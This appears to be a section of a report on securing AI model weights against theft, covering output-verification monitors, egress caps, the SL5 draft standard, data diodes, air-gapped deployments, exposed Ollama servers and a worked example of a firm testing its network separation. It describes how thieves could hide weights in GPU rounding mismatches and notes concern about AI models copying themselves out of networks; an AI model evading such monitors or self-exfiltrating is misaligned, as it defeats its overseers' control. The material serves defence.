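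*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes using a separate server to check for weights hidden in a model's outputs. Such a server can repeat the model's calculation with the same random numbers and test whether it produces the same tokens. The tokens should nearly always match, but graphics processors can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, and a thief can hide a little data among the resulting mismatches.

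The paper reports that this check would lengthen a theft from two days to more than a year, which is equivalent to dividing f in the formula by more than 180. The verification server doesn't have to answer customers quickly, so a provider can keep it disconnected most of the time. But the method only detects hidden messages, so someone has to investigate the alarm and stop the traffic. The paper warns that the method can't protect weights by itself.

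A provider that checks a running total every minute will eventually see enough harmless mismatches by chance to raise a false alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) uses a statistical test that keeps the chance of a false alarm below a set level however often the provider checks.

A provider can also monitor a whole cluster where it connects to the outside world, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes, instead of putting a monitor on every server or chip. An intruder who has tampered with the servers would still have to get past this monitor, because the servers don't control it. The monitor would not detect an employee who carries a disk out of the building.

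### Anthropic's egress controls

In a May 2025 report, Anthropic said it had introduced "preliminary" egress controls around the systems that hold its weights. They were among more than 100 new controls for ASL-3, a level on Anthropic's own safety scale. Most of the measures it highlighted followed other companies' established practice, but it described the egress controls as more unusual and experimental.

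Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time, until a thief would find it very difficult to copy a model before someone noticed. It also said that its security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Setting the limits had already helped its engineers detect and respond to intrusions, because they had to find out what data was leaving their systems and why.

Anthropic combined the caps with a rule that no employee can get access to weights alone. The employee has to use a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. The rule matters because a cap doesn't stop someone who has permission to copy the weights inside the protected area and then takes them out another way.

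The report doesn't give the size of the cap, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. Anthropic also didn't intend ASL-3 to stop insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process weights, or states that specifically target the company. It said it might eventually have to move weights to air-gapped networks, and presented the caps as a way to prepare for that.

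### The SL5 draft standard

Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI have since contributed to a plan for such networks, although their companies haven't necessarily endorsed it. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, published version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to do so within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on what takes longest to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

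The task force assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Its main example of a defender is a company that has almost fully automated its AI research. Such a company would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could manage without connecting that model to the internet.

The SL5 network has no connection to outside networks. It can include several sites joined by encrypted lines. Each line passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the traffic.

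Weight enclaves inside this network contain every system that works directly with the weights. Only tested and signed code can run in the enclaves, and researchers can't use interactive programming tools there. AI models can still write and run research experiments, but these run in confined environments elsewhere in the network.

Hardware caps the outbound traffic from each enclave. According to the draft, the cap should prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected". Suppose a 1-terabyte model produces 1 gigabyte of reports and code per day, and the company sets the cap at that rate. A thief who used the whole allowance would need 1,000 days to copy the uncompressed model, or about 71 days with 14-fold compression.

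Each enclave has to be in a single facility, and enclaves can't have direct network connections to one another. If they need to exchange more data than the cap allows, staff have to carry it on encrypted disks. A courier who delivers 1 terabyte a day moves as much data as a 93-megabit-per-second connection, so the company has to guard the disks and their keys as carefully as it guards the enclaves.

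This rule could make it impractical to train one model at several sites, because the sites normally exchange results constantly. The task force mentions daily deliveries of training updates as a speculative solution and asks for other ideas.

The caps depend on the stated assumption that the protected models are much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. If they aren't, the draft requires other controls. The camera firm's model wouldn't meet this condition over an ordinary network connection, though it might if each answer were a single byte. A large model could also fail it if it served millions of people or produced video.

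The draft suggests several ways to send less. An enclave can remove a model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer, or combine many results into one. The protected model can also write only a high-level plan, which weaker models outside the enclave carry out. This last approach resembles the gateway model in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, except that the stronger model gives instructions instead of answering questions.

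The task force hasn't set any bandwidth limits or decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. It also doesn't know whether encrypted long-distance lines can withstand attacks by the most capable states, or whether private companies can vet their employees well enough without government help.

Incoming data is another unsolved problem. A company has to bring training data into the network, and an attacker may have planted material in it that makes the model misbehave. The draft requires the company to hold outside data in a separate area until the data has been screened, but says the best available screening isn't good enough against sophisticated attackers. The task force also worries about AI models that might try to copy themselves out of the network. It expects most of the defences against states to help with this too, but hasn't yet written any specifically for it.

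### Links that carry data one way

A cap slows the data leaving a network, while a data diode can block it completely by letting data travel only inward. A typical diode is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other. An intruder can't reverse it by changing a setting, because the sensor can't emit light.

An ordinary network connection carries data both ways even when someone is only sending a file, because the receiving computer confirms what has arrived. Those confirmations can carry hidden data. A data diode blocks them, so the sender can't tell whether the file arrived. The sender therefore adds extra data that lets the receiver repair small gaps, or sends the whole file more than once.

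A diode that points into an enclave lets staff send in software and data but prevents weights from leaving through that link. A diode that points out suits a power station that wants to publish its meter readings without letting outsiders send commands to its equipment. If the enclave holds model weights, though, an intruder who is already inside can send them out through an outward diode.

The camera firm could put a diode between its weight store and its backup server. The store could send new versions to the server, but nobody could read the backups over the network. Administrators would lose their remote connection to the server, and after a disaster someone would have to fetch a disk from it. The firm seldom needs its backups, so it could probably accept the inconvenience.

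A model that answers questions has to send its answers out, so a diode that points inward isn't enough. The provider can add a second diode that points outward, but an intruder can try to send weights through it along with the answers. The outward path therefore still needs a limit on how much data leaves and a device that checks that data.

The pair of diodes still has an advantage over an ordinary two-way connection, because it forces questions and answers to take separate paths and the provider can check each path with a different, simpler device. The camera firm's one-byte device would suit the outward path. Outsiders couldn't send anything to it through the diode, so they would find a bug in it much harder to exploit.

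### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a purpose-built data centre that would run trained models at SL5. The design divides the system strictly into parts and uses data diodes to control which way data flows. The parts exchange messages through formally verified protocols, which are mathematically proven to follow their specifications. The proofs are practical only if the components are simple, so the design includes as few features as possible, down to the circuits.

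*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes the compromises in designing a data centre to withstand attack by a state. The design provides intermittent service to users who can tolerate delays, rather than constant availability. It has fixed software, no networking and purpose-built equipment. It also restricts what people can bring into the building and keeps the number of people on site to a minimum. Comer and Young saw "limited upside" in the more usual approach of adding security controls to general-purpose systems.

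RAND says such data centres can be built today with proven technologies. This seems very different from its position in 2024, when it considered SL5 impossible and doubted that ordinary products and practices could defend an internet-connected system against a capable state.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different systems. The 2024 warning concerned models that stay online and use ordinary technology. The system proposed in 2026 would have little connectivity, frozen software and restricted physical access. RAND says these constraints limit its general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An intelligence analyst may be able to wait ten minutes for an answer, but the camera firm's customers need one within a second or two, before the part reaches the reject arm.

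RAND's claim is also about a design, not a finished building that skilled attackers have tested. RAND recommends that organisations start on detailed designs and prototypes. The SL5 task force was less optimistic about the hardware in March. Its draft says current commercial accelerators don't meet all of its requirements, that their manufacturers exclude physical attacks, and that new security features take years to develop.

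The difference may arise partly because RAND's data centre only runs finished models, whereas the SL5 network also has to support training and daily research, which need more flexible software. RAND's claim still deserves some caution until someone builds and tests a prototype.

### Air-gapped models in use

Some governments run language models on isolated networks. In May 2024 Microsoft said it had installed GPT-4 in a cloud with no internet connection for US intelligence agencies, after 18 months of work. The model could read files but not learn from them. Los Alamos National Laboratory has OpenAI models on Venado, a supercomputer it moved to a classified network.

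In the MIT Lincoln Laboratory report *Securing Intelligence*, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) recommend air-gapped AI for national defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure. They argue that a cloud provider can see everything its customers ask, and cite the leak of Samsung's proprietary source code through ChatGPT. They are mainly concerned with keeping users' data secret, not with preventing the theft of weights.

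That difference matters because an air gap mostly protects whoever controls the building. When OpenAI's weights go to a government laboratory, OpenAI relies on the laboratory to guard them. This may be a good arrangement, since a nuclear weapons laboratory has strict security and does not compete with OpenAI. The camera firm is in a worse position, because once the car maker disconnects the server from the network, the firm can't withdraw its key before the lease expires.

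Updating a model takes much more work on an isolated network than in the cloud. According to tianpan.co (2026), a personal blog, changing models in the cloud can be as simple as changing a setting. With an air gap, staff have to prepare a signed package, repeat the security review and record everyone who handled the files. They also have to track the many pieces that come with a model, such as its safety filters, the tools that compressed it and the licences for each part. Each of these steps also delays fixes for known flaws. The blog gives no costs for this work.

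An isolated site also needs more staff. The SL5 draft requires two authorised people to be in protected areas at all times, which takes 336 working hours a week, or more than eight full-time jobs before allowing for holidays and sick leave. It also requires a constant escort for anyone who isn't a specially vetted employee, such as a technician from the server manufacturer.

Ordinary work becomes harder too. The draft bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video calls from protected areas. Under RAND's SL5 measures, security takes priority over keeping the service running, so staff can't connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault. They have to find the fault with the tools already inside it.

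Attackers can still get into an air-gapped network, because people have to bring things into it. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged equipment at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant that had no internet connection. It probably got in on a USB stick. Replacement parts are another possible route. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that the US Department of Commerce map the supply chains of AI data centres and discourage companies from buying components from China.

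Getting the weights out of an isolated building is harder than getting malware in, unless the thief has help from someone inside. A model's size does little to stop an insider, since a 1-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. RAND therefore wants SL5 facilities to prevent even people with approved access from taking large amounts of data out of the room.

The camera firm can't put an air gap around its hosted model, because its customers' cameras have to reach it. But it can take old versions of the model off the network, encrypt them and lock the disks in a safe, since it needs them only a few times a year. It can also install the one-byte device, although customers would then get only a score. Four more bytes would be enough to tell factory engineers where on the part the defect is, but a thief who could use all five bytes would need 74 days to copy the model instead of 370.

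## Checking that the separation holds

A firewall rule that allows too much causes no trouble until an intruder uses it, unlike one that blocks too much, which people soon notice because something stops working. The camera firm therefore has to look for rules that allow too much. It can start by scanning its systems from the internet, because strangers already do this every day. It can then attempt forbidden connections, try to send dummy data past the outbound cap, time how long it takes to withdraw access, and compare the live firewall rules with the approved ones.

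### Model servers open to the internet

Most of the evidence on exposed models concerns Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own computer. A fresh installation accepts connections only from that computer, but changing one setting opens it to the network, and Ollama doesn't require a password.

*Silent Brothers*, published by SentinelLABS in January 2026, reports the largest count, 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with Censys, which scans the internet. Many hosts were online only briefly. About 36% appeared once, while the 13% that appeared more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76% of the 7.23 million sightings.

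Far fewer servers are open at any one time than a yearly total suggests. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned every public IPv4 address (the older, shorter kind of internet address) on Ollama's default port each day for a year. They found 152,137 addresses in total but an average of 13,254 per day. On a typical day, about 775 new addresses appeared and 761 disappeared. A server that changes its address counts more than once in the total, so the daily figure is a better guide to how many servers are open.

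How many of these servers lack a password is less clear. SentinelLABS says hosts in the persistent group often do, but gives no percentage. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counted 12,269 Ollama servers with no authentication in February. Paganini's *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (2026) reports that Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints in September, only 2% of which had a web login. Mysterium sells private connections, so it benefits from alarming figures. A server without a login also may not have a model available. TechRadar's *Hundreds of LLM servers left exposed online* describes an earlier Cisco Talos scan in which only 20% of the exposed servers were actively hosting models that outsiders could use.

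The number of exposed systems seems to be growing. Underhill (2026), in *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*, reports that exposures rose by more than 60% in nine months. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* ("Open Ollama servers often bear strangers' traces"), reports that the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026. That is fewer than LeakIX found in February, but two companies' scans can differ too much to show a decline.

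LeakIX points out that a stranger who reaches an open Ollama server can list its models, run them at the owner's expense and copy their weights, including those of models the owner fine-tuned privately. The owner may have meant only to let colleagues ask questions, but the same port accepts commands for managing models. About 48% of the hosts in the SentinelLABS study also advertised tool-calling, which lets a model operate other software. A visitor to such a host might get the model to run code or summarise internal documents.

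Rapid7's scan found signs that strangers had accessed 4,209 of the servers it covered (54.8%). The signs were mostly models that the owners were unlikely to have installed. On 55 servers, the model names contained coded paths to files such as password lists, which shows that the visitors wanted those files but not that they obtained them.

### Reselling access

Some people look for open models so they can sell access to them. IT Brew's *Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (2026) describes scanners that asked how many states the United States has, about 27,000 times. An answer to this harmless-looking question shows that a model is available, and its wording can help identify the model. The security company GreyNoise counted about 80,000 requests from people mapping models in this way. One of its researchers told IT Brew that brokers could use the resulting list to sell access.

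Pillar Security documented a business of this kind, which it named Operation Bizarre Bazaar. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the operators scanned for open endpoints, tested whether they worked and sold access at a discount. HackingPassion, a blog and a weak source for prices, puts the discount at 40 to 60% and says the marketplace covered more than 30 AI providers. The sellers can undercut the providers because someone else pays for the computing, as also happens when resellers use stolen API keys to reach Claude.

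Other intruders use the models themselves. Between March and May 2026, three operators took over decoy servers run by Zenity Labs and used them to power hacking tools. In a June case described by Sysdig, the attacker needed no software flaw because the server was open and required no credentials. The owner of such a server may have no bill that shows the extra use and no account to suspend.

Few of these buyers would be interested in a defect detector. But if the camera firm's servers let visitors load their own models, anyone could use the firm's 160 graphics processors, which would delay defect detection on production lines.

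### Scanning from outside

The firm should first list every public address it uses. Its network diagram will omit servers that someone rented with a company card, so the list should also draw on cloud bills and certificate transparency logs, the public records of websites' encryption certificates. *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how the security company Intruder used these logs to find 2 million hosts with a million exposed services. Some of the owners clearly thought their services were internal.

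The scan has to run from another network, such as a mobile phone's connection with the company VPN turned off. It should try every port on both IPv4 and IPv6 addresses. An open port doesn't show what is behind it, so the scanner should then request a list of models. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) in effect recommends this step by requiring evidence from both the application and the model. An empty list still means the separation has failed, because the server answered a request from outside the network. A timeout proves little, since the same model may be reachable through another port, a web address or a tunnel.

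The firm passes if the gateway is the only server that answers, answers only on port 443, and refuses every request without a valid key. The firm fails if another server's log shows an accepted connection from the scanner's address. If the scanner received an answer from a server whose log is empty, the firm also has a logging problem. LeakIX notes that Ollama doesn't log requests by default, so a proxy in front of it has to log them. Once logging works, staff can watch for real scanners, which tend to send rapid requests to several model endpoints and ask stock questions like the one about the states.

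The firm should scan daily, because a weekly scan would have about a one in seven chance of catching a server that is open for a single day. In the year-long study by Xu and colleagues, 26.4% of the addresses appeared on only one day.

### Trying forbidden connections

Next, the firm checks the rule table from inside the network. It can't test all 315,000 pairs of machines by hand, but it can sort the machines into, say, 12 groups and test from one machine in each. That gives at most 144 combinations (12 × 12), including connections within a group. The firm should choose a different machine each time, because one node's settings may differ from those of the other 19.

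Each round of testing should begin with a connection that the rules allow, to confirm that the test machine can connect at all. If it has a loose cable, every forbidden connection will fail and the separation will appear to work. The tester then tries all ports on each forbidden destination, since a rule may block web traffic but still allow remote logins. The test should also cover the management controllers' network and any fast links between servers.

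In 2026, several AI developers disclosed that test environments they believed were isolated had routes to the internet. The firm should therefore run the same checks from its own test machines. These should include trying to look up internet addresses, because some networks allow lookups even when they block everything else.

The test passes if every allowed connection works, every forbidden one fails, and the firewall raises an alarm for each blocked connection that the table marks for an alarm. A failure usually appears in the firewall log as an "allow" entry for a pair that isn't in the table. A connection that succeeds but isn't in the log is worse, because the traffic must have gone around the firewall. The firm can automate these checks and run them weekly and after every rule change.

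### Sending dummy weights out

To test the outbound cap, a manager authorises a tester to simulate a theft. The tester puts 16 gigabytes of random data on a node that isn't serving customers and tries to send it to a machine the firm controls outside the protected area. The tester doesn't use real weights because they would leak if the cap failed. The node must be out of service so that none of the random data reaches customers' cameras.

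The tester tries each outbound route separately, including the log server and the management controllers, and records how much arrives. The firm doesn't have to wait for the whole file. At the one-byte device's limit of 4,000 bits per second, the most that can get through in an hour is:

4,000 × 3,600 / 8 = 1.8 million bytes

If more than 1.8 megabytes arrives, the cap has failed. The firm should also compare the amount received with the limiter's count. If the receiver has 50 megabytes and the limiter recorded 1.8, the rest took another route.

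The test separately measures whether anyone notices the transfer. The firm might require an alarm within 15 minutes, then repeat the test at a quarter of the permitted rate to see whether its staff would notice a slower theft.

NIST's SP 800-53 includes a control that requires such tests but lets each organisation choose how often to run them. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* adopts that control without setting an interval. The camera firm could reasonably test every three months, and also whenever it replaces the limiter or adds an outbound connection.

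### Withdrawing access and timing it

The firm creates a technician's account for the test and sets aside a spare camera. Each sends one request per second. An administrator then cancels the account and the camera's key, and the tester measures how long the gateway keeps accepting requests from each. The test has to cover both gateway servers, since one may still be using an old list of valid keys.

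The firm has to set its own pass mark, perhaps 60 seconds for each. Other cameras must keep working, or staff will hesitate to cancel a key in an emergency. If the test fails, the gateway's log will contain requests accepted after the cancellation. The usual cause is a login token that stays valid until it expires. If tokens last an hour, a dismissed technician sending one query per second could send another 3,600. Tokens that expire sooner reduce that number but make the gateway depend more heavily on the identity service.

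The server at the car maker's factory needs a different pass criterion because it runs on a five-day lease. The firm can disconnect an identical server in its own office and check that the model stops when the lease ends. It should also set the server's clock back to see whether that keeps the model running.

A monthly test is enough for accounts and camera keys. When an employee leaves, the firm can also run a check at no extra cost by comparing the time they left with the last time the gateway accepted their login.

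### Comparing live rules with approved ones

The firm keeps its approved rules in a file that nobody can change without a second person's agreement. Every night, a program collects the live rules from the firewalls, the cloud accounts and the servers, then lists any differences from that file. It should compare what each rule allows as well as its name, because a rule called "camera gateway" might once have allowed one port and now allow all of them.

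The firm passes if there are no differences and every rule has a current owner and an unexpired review date. After a failure, the change log shows who altered the rule without a matching approval, and when. A person should review the exceptions monthly and ask about any rule that has carried no traffic for 90 days. Some of these rules will belong to quarterly jobs, so the firm shouldn't delete them automatically.

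This comparison can miss an open port when other software overrides the firewall. Docker, a popular program for running containers, commonly causes this problem. When someone publishes a container's port in the usual way, Docker makes it reachable from other machines and routes the traffic around ufw, a widely used Linux firewall tool. Cornelißen warns that blocking the port in ufw then has no effect, even though the rule looks correct.

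### The camera firm's results

Suppose the firm's first round of tests goes as follows:

| Test | What the firm tried | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan from the internet | All ports on 46 public addresses | The gateway refused requests without a key, but a rented test server listed its models to the scanner | Fail |
| Forbidden connections | 144 combinations of source and destination | All allowed connections worked; all others failed and raised the required alarms | Pass |
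| Dummy transfer | Random data from one node for an hour | 1.8 megabytes arrived; the alarm came after 4 minutes | Pass |
| Withdrawn access | One technician's account and one camera key | The account stopped after 20 seconds and the camera after 35 | Pass |
| Rule comparison | All firewalls on the firm's list | No differences; one temporary rule due to expire in three days | Pass |
| Repeat scan after repair | The same addresses, plus all newly rented ones | Only the gateway answered | Pass |

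Nine days earlier, an engineer had rented the test server to try a compressed, 8-gigabyte copy of the model. The engineer ran it in a Docker container, blocked its port in ufw and assumed outsiders couldn't reach it. The server wasn't on the firm's list of machines, so the rule comparison missed it, but the scan found it because the firm had taken the scan's addresses from its cloud bill.

Someone might already have used the open port, so closing it wouldn't have been enough. The firm disconnected the server, saved its disk and logs, replaced every password and key stored on it, and then deleted the server. The model list contained nothing unfamiliar, but an intruder could have removed an entry, so this didn't prove that nobody had got in.

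The software had kept no record of requests, but the cloud company's figures showed that the server had sent out only 0.3 gigabytes in nine days, too little to include the 8-gigabyte model file. Even compressed to 1.15 bits per weight, as Brown and colleagues managed with a small language model, a copy would have taken up 1.15 gigabytes. The firm could reasonably conclude that nobody had stolen the whole model.

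To prevent a repeat, the firm now publishes container ports only to the server itself, and engineers connect through a VPN that requires a login. It also blocks incoming connections in the cloud company's firewall, which is outside the server, so Docker can't bypass it. New rented servers get this rule automatically and are added to the scan list immediately.

### How separation decays

A network that passes every test in January may fail in June without anyone attacking it. One cause is temporary exceptions that nobody removes. If the firm grants two a month and forgets to remove one in five, after three years it will have about 14 left over, more than the ten kinds of connection it originally approved. It can avoid most of this by giving every exception an expiry date that the firewall enforces, so that anyone who still needs the connection has to ask again.

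A firewall rule can also become wrong without being changed, because it normally names an address, and that address may later pass to a different machine. If the firm retires its deployment host and gives the old address to a web server, that server can reach the weight store. The daily comparison would show no difference, because the rule has not changed. The firm should delete a machine's rules when it retires the machine.

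New services add routes faster than security staff can review them, and owners often neglect the services afterwards. Xu and colleagues tracked Ollama servers running versions older than the fixes for five known flaws. For each flaw, at most 2.9% of the servers had upgraded at the same address by the end of the study. The share of outdated servers fell for some flaws, mainly because old servers disappeared and new ones ran newer software. Rapid7 also found markers from June that strangers had left in servers' model lists and that were still there in November, so the owners had either not checked the lists or not recognised what they saw.

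Forgotten copies of the weights accumulate in a similar way, so the firm should repeat its search for them after every release.

Contractors' links are easy to forget because the person who requested one may leave before the contractor does. A company that services the server room's cooling might keep a remote connection for years after losing the contract. The firm should set each link to expire when the contract ends and ask the contractor for a current list of people who use it. If nobody at either company can explain a link, the firm should turn it off and see whether anyone reports losing access.

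### Routes that nobody tried

A passed test covers only the routes the testers tried. The scan by Xu and colleagues would have missed an Ollama server on an IPv6 address or an unusual port, and the firm's scan will miss a server that doesn't appear in its cloud bill, the certificate logs or its own lists. The forbidden-connection test uses ordinary connection attempts, so it doesn't show whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in the gateway and continue from there. None of the five tests would detect a competitor who trains an imitation model through a valid account, or a technician who walks out with a disk.

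The firm can put a dummy file in the weight store and hire outside testers to try to steal it, without first showing them the rule table. People who designed a network tend to test the routes they had in mind. Outsiders may try the cooling contractor's link, or call the help desk and ask for a new password.

Two separate teams can also give a rough estimate of how many routes remain undiscovered. If one team finds a routes, the other finds b, and c of them are the same, the estimated total is:

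N = ab / c

Suppose one team finds six routes and the other finds five, with three in common. Together they have found eight different routes, and the estimated total is 6 × 5 / 3 = 10, so about two remain unfound. With such small numbers, the estimate could easily be wrong by several routes. It is also likely to be too low, because both teams will tend to find the obvious routes and miss the same obscure ones.
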